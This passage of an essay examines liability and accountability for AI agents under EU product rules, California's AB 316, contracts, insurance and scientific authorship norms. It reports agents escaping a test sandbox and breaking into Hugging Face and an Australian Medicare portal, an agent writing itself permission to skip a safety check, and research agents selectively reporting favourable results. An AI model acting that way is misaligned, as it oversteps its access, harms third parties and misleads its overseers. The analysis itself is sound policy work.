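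There are good arguments for holding developers strictly liable. A developer can fix a fault for all its customers at once, and it usually has the test results a victim would need to prove carelessness. Strict liability would also make the developer take into account the losses that remain after it has taken reasonable care.

Strict liability works poorly for the largest harms, which worry its supporters most. Suppose a developer worth €10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing €1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is €10 billion, but the developer cannot pay more than it owns, so it expects to pay at most €100 million. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insured. For risks of that size, a legislature probably also needs rules that apply before any harm occurs.

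Herbosch's argument is convincing for ordinary commercial accidents like the burst seal, which existing rules can handle. It is less convincing for agents that break into other companies' computers, and the article covers only AI that does specific tasks.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. Injured people do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Member states must have the directive in their national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market or into service after that date.

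The directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. The developer of an AI system therefore counts as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover non-commercial free and open-source software, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for that product.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Under a recital, which guides interpretation but has less force than an article, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap started from such behaviour, but under the directive it does not excuse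 the manufacturer from paying compensation.

A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, so the platform behind the purchasing agent would probably have control throughout the agent's working life.

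The platform could still argue that its software was sound and that the danger came from a note saved during the customer's work. It might add that the directive does not treat information as a product. The technician would reply that an agent that can write itself permission to skip a safety check is badly designed, whatever is in the note. The technician's argument seems stronger, because the directive takes into account how learning affects a product's safety. No court has yet had the chance to decide the question.

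If the technician won, the pump maker's neglect of the notes would not reduce what the platform owed. A third party's carelessness can't reduce a manufacturer's liability, though the victim's own carelessness can. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either.

A manufacturer can still avoid liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available, not just its own, could not have revealed the defect while the product was in its control. Member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product.

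The directive also makes cases easier to prove:

- A victim who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. A recital says that this includes a product without the logging that the law requires.
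- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. In a claim about AI, the victim does not have to explain how the system works.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If an agent's learning amounts to a substantial modification, this period can restart. The new rules might then also cover an agent that went on sale before December 2026, since the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new.

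The directive's largest limitation is the kind of damage it covers. Only natural persons can recover, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Financial loss without injury or physical damage (pure economic loss) does not trigger liability, and neither do privacy violations or discrimination on their own. PocketOS could not have recovered anything under the directive for its deleted database, nor could Brandt for its lost orders. Such victims need a contract claim, negligence or another national rule.

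### The directive that the Commission withdrew

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped claimants recover some of those losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to support claims based on fault, including claims by companies. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

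The European Parliament returned to AI liability on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called withdrawing the directive a big mistake and asked for it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted an act that also covers testing and development, and pointed out that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

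Van Sparrentak's comparison is of limited help because the new product liability rules already cover an AI system that injures someone as a charger might. But Kokalari's answer overlooks victims, since the AI Act doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. The Act sets rules for how companies build and use AI, and authorities can penalise those that don't comply. The strongest case for another law concerns losses that neither the product liability rules nor the AI Act covers, such as a company's costs after a stranger's agent has entered its systems.

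### What California's AB 316 leaves open

If the seal case came to a Californian court, AB 316 would stop both the platform and the pump maker from arguing that the agent had caused the harm autonomously. The technician would still have to make the rest of the case, because AB 316 does not make liability strict. The pump maker could still say that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen how three harmless-looking notes would combine, or that the platform was more at fault. The first two arguments look a lot like the one the law forbids, but being unable to predict what the agent would do may still be a defence. Much will depend on whether judges ask if the firm could have foreseen this exact order, or only that an agent whose memory nobody reads might eventually buy the wrong part.

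### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards and in a closed test environment. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), reports that agents running on these models escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face's working systems. The agents took about 17,000 actions in under two days. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the intrusion. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed some days later that its models were responsible.

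Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. This happened because someone had left test environments connected to the internet by mistake.

In the other OpenAI case, which took longer to come out, one of the company's agents entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The public body with the best claim to question OpenAI therefore could not do so for three months. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

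Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach, and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately, TechSpot's midian182 reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Altman declined to appear at Hawley's hearing on 30 September. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of recent meetings with members of Congress. The Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission are also investigating.

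After the breach, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September under the state's computer-access law, according to Yuqing Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI acknowledged that the breach was serious but called the suit "completely without merit". The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, not damages, so winning the suit would not compensate anyone.

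Europe's new product liability rules would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because companies cannot claim under them. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that it neither sold the product nor put it into service, and OpenAI was still testing these models. Van Sparrentak's proposal would cover this situation. Hugging Face could still try an ordinary negligence claim, most obviously over OpenAI's decision to run hacking tests with reduced safeguards.

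### The problem of intent

To illustrate the puzzle, Ohm told the senators that if they took any long report on what happened at OpenAI and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", it "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The agents entered Hugging Face, but they can't be defendants. OpenAI's staff can be, but none of them told the agents to do it. The law requires the wrongful act and the guilty mind together, and here they are separate. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told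 Johnson that the current statute would not be the place to look for a charge.

Lawyers have suggested two ways around this. One relies on earlier incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company whose agents broke out could say it didn't know they might, because after several incidents every developer knows. That is fair, but a developer can know that agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that they are breaking into this one now. That looks more like recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk, than intent.

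Cohen and colleagues therefore turn to the Act's provision on recklessness. They argue that a company that switches off safeguards and gives a capable model even a restricted link to the internet may be disregarding a known risk. They cite Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers and did damage without further direction. A US appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991.

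The comparison with Morris is weak on intent. The provision punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage, so the access itself must be intentional. Morris meant his program to get into other people's computers, even if it caused more damage than he planned, whereas OpenAI says it was trying to contain its agents. No court has decided how the Act applies when an AI system makes the intrusion.

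Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it. They present this record as a defence against a charge of recklessness. It would also help everyone else identify who took the risk. But it might be the prosecution's best evidence if it shows that someone noticed the danger and went ahead to meet a deadline.

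Ohm told the hearing that state negligence and product liability claims, and laws against unfair business practices, may already cover such incidents. Negligence avoids the problem of intent because it depends on whether people took enough care, not on what they wanted. Ohm still preferred new legislation to years of confusing case law.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

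At the hearing, Hawley summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", which describes strict liability. But the plan he had announced the day before makes developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Victims bringing civil claims would have to prove more than ordinary carelessness, which is harder than meeting the existing negligence standard.

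### When several firms' agents cause one loss

Suppose three companies' agents arranged the July order between them. The pump maker's agent asked an outside parts-matching agent for an equivalent seal, and Keller's sales agent confirmed the match without asking what the seal was for. No person approved the combination, and each agent's step looks harmless in its own firm's log.

Under AB 316, no company can blame its own AI, but each can still blame the others. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that legislators should say how to divide liability in such cases, and lists three ways. To compare them, suppose the technician's loss is €200,000 and a court puts 50% of the fault on the pump maker, 30% on the parts-matching firm, which has gone bankrupt, and 20% on Keller.

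- Under joint and several liability, the technician can collect all €200,000 from either surviving company. The one that pays can then try to recover a share from the others.
- Under proportional fault, each company pays only for its own part. The technician gets €100,000 from the pump maker and €40,000 from Keller, and loses the remaining €60,000.
- Under a rebuttable presumption, the developer of the agent that coordinated the work bears the main responsibility unless it can prove otherwise. The technician at least knows whom to sue first.

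Joint and several liability is best for the victim, and the EU directive uses it where several companies are liable for the same damage. It also gives large firms a reason to check which other agents their own agents deal with. But Keller might have to pay the whole €200,000, five times its own share, and could recover nothing from the bankrupt firm. Cautious companies may respond by refusing to deal with small companies.

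The presumption works well when one agent is plainly in charge, but badly when agents bargain as equals, as a buyer's and a seller's do. In this example it would also point to the pump maker's platform, even though the parts-matching firm might have made the worst mistake.

All three methods depend on knowing which company's agent did what. Anita Srinivasan therefore also calls for a log entry at every handoff and for identity standards that connect each agent to its developer. Without those standards, even a perfect log may name an agent that nobody will admit to owning.

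### Moving the loss by contract

Companies can agree in advance who bears a loss. Suppose the pump maker pays its platform €2,000 a month, and the contract limits the platform's liability to a year's fees, or €24,000. If the accident costs the pump maker €400,000 and the platform was wholly to blame, the pump maker still bears €376,000. Such a cap gives the platform less reason to be careful, even though only the platform can redesign the memory feature.

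The cap can't bind the technician, who never agreed to it. The EU directive also forbids any contract term or national law that limits what a manufacturer owes an injured person. The technician could therefore claim the full €200,000 from the platform. Companies have more freedom in contracts with each other. For example, a small software firm can get a manufacturer that builds the firm's software into a product to agree not to recover compensation from the firm.

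An indemnity works in the other direction: one party promises to cover the other's losses. A bank could let customers' agents into their accounts on condition that each customer covers any losses the bank suffers from what the agent does there. A household can't negotiate such a term or insure against it as easily as a large business can, although consumer law may strike out terms that are too unfair. An indemnity also covers only what the party giving it can pay, so a start-up with €50,000 in the bank could cover only an eighth of the losses from the seal accident.

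### What insurers can cover

Insurance can pay for the damage, but a company that uses an agent may need several policies. General liability insurance usually covers injuries and damaged property, professional liability insurance covers clients' financial losses from bad work, and cyber insurance covers break-ins. An agent's mistake can cause a loss that none of these policies covers. For example, if the purchasing agent overpays a genuine supplier by €50,000, nobody is hurt, no property is damaged, no client loses money and no intruder has entered the system.

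Some general liability policies now explicitly exclude AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If an American pump maker's policy includes the broadest of these, it might have no cover for the technician's burns, because the seal order came from a language model. The pump maker should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers an injury that results from an agent's purchase.

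Nearly all of the agent products in Staufer and colleagues' index rely on three families of models, so one bad update could bring insurers thousands of claims in the same week. Car accidents, by contrast, mostly happen one at a time. Premiums are also hard to set for an adaptive agent, because its behavior may change after the insurer assesses it.

Insurance can weaken a firm's incentive to prevent losses, because the insurer covers them. Premiums can restore that incentive if they depend on the firm's precautions. In the earlier example, the monthly review reduced expected losses from €12,000 a year to €4,000. An insurer that could verify the review could lower the premium by up to €8,000, which would more than cover the review's €6,000 cost. But the insurer would need records of who read the notes and what they tested, and a firm that did the review without keeping those records would pay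 the same premium as a firm that did no review.

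## Responsibility for scientific claims and experiments

Suppose the university's laboratory agent finishes its six weeks of experiments and drafts a paper about the best battery material it found. If the paper is wrong, compensation won't fix it, so someone has to answer other scientists' questions and correct or withdraw the claim. The group leader must be accountable for what the paper says and for how the agent ran the experiments.

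### Why an AI system can't be an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, expects every author to contribute substantially to the work, help draft or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. An agent can arguably do the first two, but the ICMJE excludes AI systems from authorship because they can't take responsibility for the accuracy and originality of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, agrees and adds that an AI tool has no legal standing to declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

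In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) defend the rule even for agents that can carry out a whole project. They give the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent who should have been watching is responsible for it. They argue that today's agents, like the child, cause things without understanding any duty or wanting to fulfil it. They accept that some philosophers set a lower bar for moral agency and that later systems might qualify.

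The rule can be justified without agreement among philosophers. Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, gives practical reasons for it: an AI system can't testify in a misconduct investigation, face professional sanctions or respond to criticism after publication. The last reason is doubtful, since an agent can write a good reply to a critic. But the agent has no career to lose if the reply is false, so it doesn't face the consequences that accountability requires.

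A harder objection is that some papers may have no eligible author. If the group leader only set a goal in January and read a draft in March, the agent did nearly everything, and the leader may not have contributed enough to qualify either. Resnik and colleagues answer that people should do more of the work, preferably from the start. Failing that, someone could audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment. These tasks could become token work to earn authorship, but an audit or a repeated experiment is still more useful to readers than another paragraph of prose.

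Resnik and Hosseini also give human authors three duties: to oversee the agent as if it were a graduate student who will make mistakes, to disclose what it did, and to answer for the research. If the agent invents data, the scientist should answer for that too. US rules treat reckless conduct as possible research misconduct, and Resnik and Hosseini have argued elsewhere that using AI to do research without reviewing its output is reckless. They concede that such a charge would be unprecedented, and that institutions need guidance on how to distinguish recklessness from negligence.

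### Who controls a delegated claim

Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, argue that responsibility survives delegation however much of the work a machine did. Their condition for presenting a claim g is

P(g) = 1 ⇒ V(g) = 1 ∧ R(g) ≠ ∅

P(g) = 1 means someone presents the claim as scientifically warranted. V(g) = 1 means people have completed the checks such a claim needs. R(g) is the set of people who accept responsibility for presenting the claim, and it must include at least one person. The machine's share of the work, O(g), runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't appear in the condition.

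They also require the lead researcher to keep "guidance control", which the formula leaves out. The term comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and here it means being able to recognise and act on reasons to approve, correct, repeat or reject the work. Research is a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting on the result. The lead researcher may hand all of the doing to students or to an agent, but must keep control of the rest for their signature to count.

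Suppose the agent's draft claims that the new material keeps 90% of its capacity after 500 charging cycles. The group leader chose the question, reads the raw measurements, has an assistant test a fresh sample, and cuts a weakly supported paragraph about why the material works. The leader can then present the claim about capacity. If the leader only polishes the prose, V(g) is still 0, and the claim isn't ready to present even if it is true. Peer review doesn't change this, because authors who submit unchecked work are leaving their own job to the reviewers.

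The weak point is V(g), which is either 0 or 1 and so doesn't distinguish careful checks from careless ones. Stoyanov and Ilieva let the type of claim determine what checking it needs, so a laboratory with low standards could give itself a 1 after a quick check. They suggest that future versions measure the quality of the checking separately.

### Results that nobody can check

Agents may eventually produce results that no person can verify, such as a model of a living cell with equations too complex for anyone to understand. In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) suggest that scientists might label such knowledge provisional, as they do with papers not yet reviewed.

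Stoyanov and Ilieva want the responsible researcher to understand the essential chain of evidence and inference behind a result, though not to be able to redo every step. Without that understanding, they hold, nobody may present the result as warranted. Caparelli Piochi is more permissive and lets authors publish even if nobody can explain the model's reasoning, but holds them responsible for the tests they designed, for admitting what those tests can't show, and for the decision to publish.

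The permissive view seems right for the battery material. If three laboratories can make it and measure the same capacity, it doesn't matter much that nobody knows why the agent tried that composition. The permissive view is much less reassuring for a forecast of what a drug will do to patients over 30 years, because no test available today would expose a mistake in time. Researchers can report such a forecast as the output of a model, but they shouldn't ask a regulator to rely on it.

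Hosseini and colleagues think that heavy reliance on agents in research could also create the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias described. The machine can't be responsible. They write that the people using it would not be fully responsible either if they had too little training, did not know its limits or could not check a result because it was too complicated for them. The harm could spread well beyond the laboratory if a health or farming policy rests on the result.

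As with the faulty seals, someone is to blame in most of these cases. Whoever gave researchers the agent without training them to use it was careless, and researchers who couldn't check a result could still have said so in the paper.

Hosseini and Resnik, who wrote the *Hastings* essay with a third author, took a firmer position with Pennock eight months later. They called it "morally indefensible" for nobody to be responsible when an agent commits misconduct, and concluded that the humans using the agent must take responsibility. This conclusion settles who should answer to critics but leaves open who deserves blame.

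The essay proposes that one team member serve as "AI guarantor" and take responsibility for the integrity of the AI's contributions. This could work well if the guarantor can delay a paper. But a junior researcher given the role at a week's notice would be another moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little power to prevent.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts

A machine's work should be easiest to check in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer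 can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program can verify every step. If a proof passes this check, the formal statement follows from the axioms, even if no mathematician has understood the argument. For papers with such proofs, this removes most of the worry about theorems that nobody can check.

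People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one when formalizing it, and Lean will correctly verify a proof of the easy one. A proof checker also can't determine whether a result is new or important, or who deserves credit for the idea.

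The other 55%, about 397 papers, need ordinary reading. If each takes an expert two days, reading them all would take one person 794 working days, or more than three years. Stoyanov and Ilieva would accept posting unread manuscripts as candidates for others to examine, as long as nobody presented them as established. OpenAI withdrew the three faulty papers itself, as a responsible author should, but readers also need to know which of the remaining papers a person has checked.

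Reporting only successes matters less for proofs than for laboratory experiments, because a correct proof remains correct however many other problems the model failed to solve. But if an agent ran 4,000 experiments on treatments that did nothing, and 5% looked effective by chance, it could produce 200 papers reporting false discoveries. The laboratory's paper therefore has to include the number of compositions the agent tried as well as a description of the best one.

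### Credit for an enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic said about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought Anthropic had more likely understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

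The two findings could resemble each other for several reasons, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Claude learned of the work in training | A list of what the training data contained |
| Someone read the Copenhagen team's conversations | Logs of who opened them |
| Anthropic's staff steered the agents towards the right place | Every instruction that people gave, with its date |
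| Both teams found the same thing independently | The agents' path through the databases |

Anthropic's statement addresses the first two explanations, while Mestre's suspicion concerns the third. Nothing in the public accounts rules out the fourth.

Stoyanov and Ilieva propose a procedure for such cases. The agent records its significant steps as it works, instead of composing a plausible derivation afterwards. The lead researcher then asks whether each step is justified and whether the idea behind it could have come from someone else, especially from unpublished work that another researcher gave to an AI system. If doubt remains, the researcher refers the case to the model's provider or to an authorised independent auditor. In the enzyme dispute, the provider also claims the discovery, so the case would have to go to the auditor.

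Recording what people contributed is just as important. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) recommends noting each decisive human contribution, such as an expert suggesting the key variable or a technician reporting that something went wrong, so that the model doesn't get too much credit. Companies have a reason to leave these contributions out, because crediting a discovery to the agent alone is good advertising and blaming an accident on the agent alone gives the company an excuse.

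A search of the published literature couldn't have uncovered the Copenhagen work, but AI research systems often lack even that basic check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of these systems, found that only 9 of 24 reported any way of checking that their results were new.

### A responsibility map for the laboratory

Experiments need people who can act while the work is going on. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, proposes a "responsibility map" that names who authorises an experiment, monitors it, suspends it, verifies its results, investigates failures and reports them. For the battery laboratory it might look like this:

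| Task | Person | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | Group leader | The range of compositions and temperatures the agent may try |
| Monitor | Research assistant | Live measurements, and cover at weekends |
| Suspend | Anyone in the building | A switch that stops the robot and cools the furnace safely |
| Verify | A colleague outside the project | Leftover powder and time to repeat the test |
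| Investigate | The department's safety officer | Logs that the agent can't edit |
| Report | Head of department | Permission to contact the funder and the journal |

King ties responsibility to control, knowledge and the capacity to prevent harm, so the last column is as important as the names. For instance, the research assistant monitoring the agent when it dropped sample 31 saw only a list with no sign of the copied file. Because the assistant lacked that knowledge, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the list.

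The map also names an investigator who did not authorise the work. The group leader approved the agent's right to drop samples, so they might well blame the backup program if they ran the inquiry.

### Agents that act under a scientist's name

A shared computing centre has hundreds of users, and it needs to know whom to ask when an agent wastes a week of machine time. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe a platform that handles this by running each agent under its user's identity:

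1. A scientist logs in with a university account, and the platform starts a private workspace for them.
2. It puts a fresh token in the workspace for the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines.
3. Every program there, including the agent, runs as that scientist. The scheduler treats a job from the agent as the scientist's own.
4. The agent can read logs and edit files in the scientist's project folders without asking. It needs approval to write anywhere else, since it might otherwise change its own permission settings.
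5. It needs approval for every workflow it submits, even if the scientist has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

These are the default settings. The design includes an "autopilot" level, but the developers haven't moved any kind of action to it. They first want evidence that the agent can do a given kind of action reliably without correction, and they had not yet collected user feedback for this when they wrote the paper.

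Their main case study was a reconstruction of the Event Horizon Telescope's images of the black hole in the galaxy M87. The first two runs failed because three of the four software packages they needed were missing. When the user asked for help, the agent read the error reports, found the cause and, with the user's approval, rebuilt the packages. It also fixed three other problems. The third run completed all 55 jobs in 8 minutes and 34 seconds, less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two prompts.

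The study shows that the controls worked in real use. It had no comparison group, and Thareja and colleagues say it doesn't measure how much effort the platform saves. A run without failures shows only that the programs finished, so astronomers still have to judge whether the picture of the black hole is right.

Running the agent as the user always gives the computing centre a person to ask, but it has two drawbacks. Like the shared agents that Elsayed and Jones describe, the agent gets all of a person's access rights, so only the approval step stops a professor's agent from deleting the group's data. The scheduler's record also doesn't separate what the scientist did from what the agent did. The platform can store their conversation only if the scientist has agreed, so if a scientist later says that the agent misunderstood an instruction, the centre may have no way to check.

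### Permission to run an instrument, authority to change the experiment

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) set limits for a whole series of experiments at once. Their agent looked for the best chemical for making a dye by choosing which of 28 small reactions to measure and interpreting the results. A researcher approved the goal, the method, the samples and the maximum number of measurements, and separately gave the agent permission to act. Software outside the agent checked every request against these limits.

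The software refused 12 requests in the first 52 minutes, including one made before the researcher had switched the agent on. Later the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from anyone, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. It correctly flagged failed samples, and its ranking matched a conventional analysis of the same data. In a replay of the recorded data, it reached the best reaction at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 measurements for a random order. However, each condition had only one reaction, so the study can't show how often the same chemical would perform best again.

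About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher bypassed its controls by raising the limit from 20 measurements to 30 so that every sample could be measured. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the record without a new approval. It did no harm, because the campaign used exactly 20 measurements. But laboratories need to make limits easy to amend properly, or busy people will bypass them.

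An agent can affect an experiment in ways that limits on samples and measurements don't cover. In August 2026 Anthropic announced the Model Hardware Standard, a common interface that lets agents operate laboratory instruments. At the biotechnology company Genentech, an early user, Claude coordinated a robotic arm and two other instruments to measure protein. According to the announcement, Genentech's researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that errors from foaming were physical failures, not software bugs, and could only be corrected physically.

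Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, adds that Claude's first response produced more foam. According to the fullest account, in the elmerdata.ai blog post *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The researchers told it to use a clean well and mix less, and it did so for the rest of the run.

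In a laboratory, a second attempt acts on a sample that the first has already changed. Retrying is a better habit in software, where a failed database query usually leaves everything as it was. Safety limits on the instrument might not have helped, because an agent can ruin a sample while staying well within them. The case suggests separate rules for repeating a command and repeating a physical act. The agent could resend a lost message without limit, but after a physical failure it would have to leave that sample alone and either take a fresh one from a fixed allowance or ask a person.

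According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a company blog post, the fix of mixing less ended up in reusable skills that Claude can apply again. Mixing less helps with a protein that foams but is wrong for a powder that settles, so a laboratory should treat the fix as a learned procedure and test it before an agent uses it elsewhere.

The elmerdata.ai post describes a less obvious case at Carnegie Mellon University. An agent measured how a dye responded at different concentrations and judged the resulting curve too poor. It discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and ran the test again without human input. The team had designed the agent to do this, and an expert might well have made the same choice. But someone who repeats an experiment until the curve looks good can produce a false result without faking any data. The agent could reasonably have the authority to repeat the test,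 as long as it can't remove the first plate's results from the record.

At the University of Washington, an agent on the same interface monitors a DNA-copying reaction and asks the researcher whether to stop. Asking can also delay work. At the quantum computing company QuEra, Claude sometimes paused overnight because nobody was there to give approval.

QuEra partly solved this problem with a script its agent developed to return a laser to the right frequency. The script now runs without a model making each decision, and it succeeded in 695 of 700 tests. People can read such a script and approve it once, and it won't adapt afterwards. This works for a task that stays the same, like holding a laser steady, but not for a search in which each result changes what to try next.

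### The A-Lab's 41 materials

Berkeley's A-Lab was the subject of an early dispute over a machine's discoveries. In 2023 its team reported that the automated laboratory had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks, a success rate of 71%. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) recounts that the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the compounds was truly new. Palgrave's criticism spread on social media, and *Nature* eventually published a formal correction in which the team acknowledged the paper's limitations.

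The robots had made real powders, but critics disputed what the powders were and whether anyone had made them before. People had put their names to the claims, so the critics had somebody to question, and the authors eventually corrected the record. But others still repeat the original claim, as Shin and colleagues did in 2025.

### Disclosure and named verifiers

Most journals now ask authors to disclose their use of AI, often with a single question that does not distinguish using AI to check grammar from using it to design an experiment. Several proposals would make these disclosures more useful.

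| Proposal | What the authors disclose | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Resnik and colleagues | Substantial, deliberate uses, with the system's version and exact contribution | The human authors |
| Caparelli Piochi | One of four levels, from tool to autonomous discoverer | At the top two levels, named people for specific parts of the work |
| Stoyanov and Ilieva | The AI's significant contributions, backed by a record made during the work | The people who accept the claim |

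Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes that authors state which kinds of work the AI did, such as suggesting hypotheses, designing experiments, analysing data or writing code, and name the person responsible for verifying each contribution. This is more useful than reporting a single level of AI involvement, which is too crude in the same way as a single autonomy score for the purchasing agent. The battery agent, for example, may have designed every experiment but had no part in choosing the question. If a paper lists "data analysis: AI, verified by the research assistant", a critic who doubts the analysis knows to ask the research assistant about it.

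These measures depend on authors disclosing their use of AI. Caparelli Piochi cites a 2024 analysis of 950,000 papers, which estimated that 9% to 16% of those in computer science used AI, while fewer than 3% disclosed it. These figures are old and concern writing more than experiments, but researchers still have a motive to hide AI's part in their work, because they can then claim all the credit. Naming the person who verified the AI's work might weaken that motive a little, because checking would then earn credit.

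The strongest objection is that experts can't check work as fast as agents produce it. Mo notes that the length of tasks agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If human checking stayed constant, the gap could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 in five years. This is a rough extrapolation, since an agent that can work for longer doesn't necessarily publish more claims, and software can do some of the checking, but it is hard to dispute that the gap will grow. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect ideas to become almost free while the cost of physical tests stays high, so that the backlog shifts to laboratory experiments.

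Mo proposes three levels of review, in which software checks everything for consistency, people inspect a random sample and anything the software flags, and experts fully review only the claims with the most at stake. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) describes a tool that helps by pointing reviewers to the important or suspicious papers in a large collection of AI-written ones. The sample has to include logs and code as well as papers. Mo cites a study of two AI research systems whose faults, such as choosing favourable tests or reporting only the best results, were easy to miss in the finished paper and became apparent only in those records.

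Fewer people may also be able to judge scientific results in the future. Hosseini and colleagues worry that agents will take over the routine work through which students learn this skill, and suggest that laboratories reserve some of that work for people.

An agent can work too fast for a laboratory to promise to review everything it produces, but that doesn't entitle the laboratory to publish claims that nobody has verified. If two people at the battery laboratory can each properly check one material a week, the group can vouch for about a hundred a year. If the agent proposes 5,000, the group can publish the rest as a list of candidates and state plainly that nobody has tested them.
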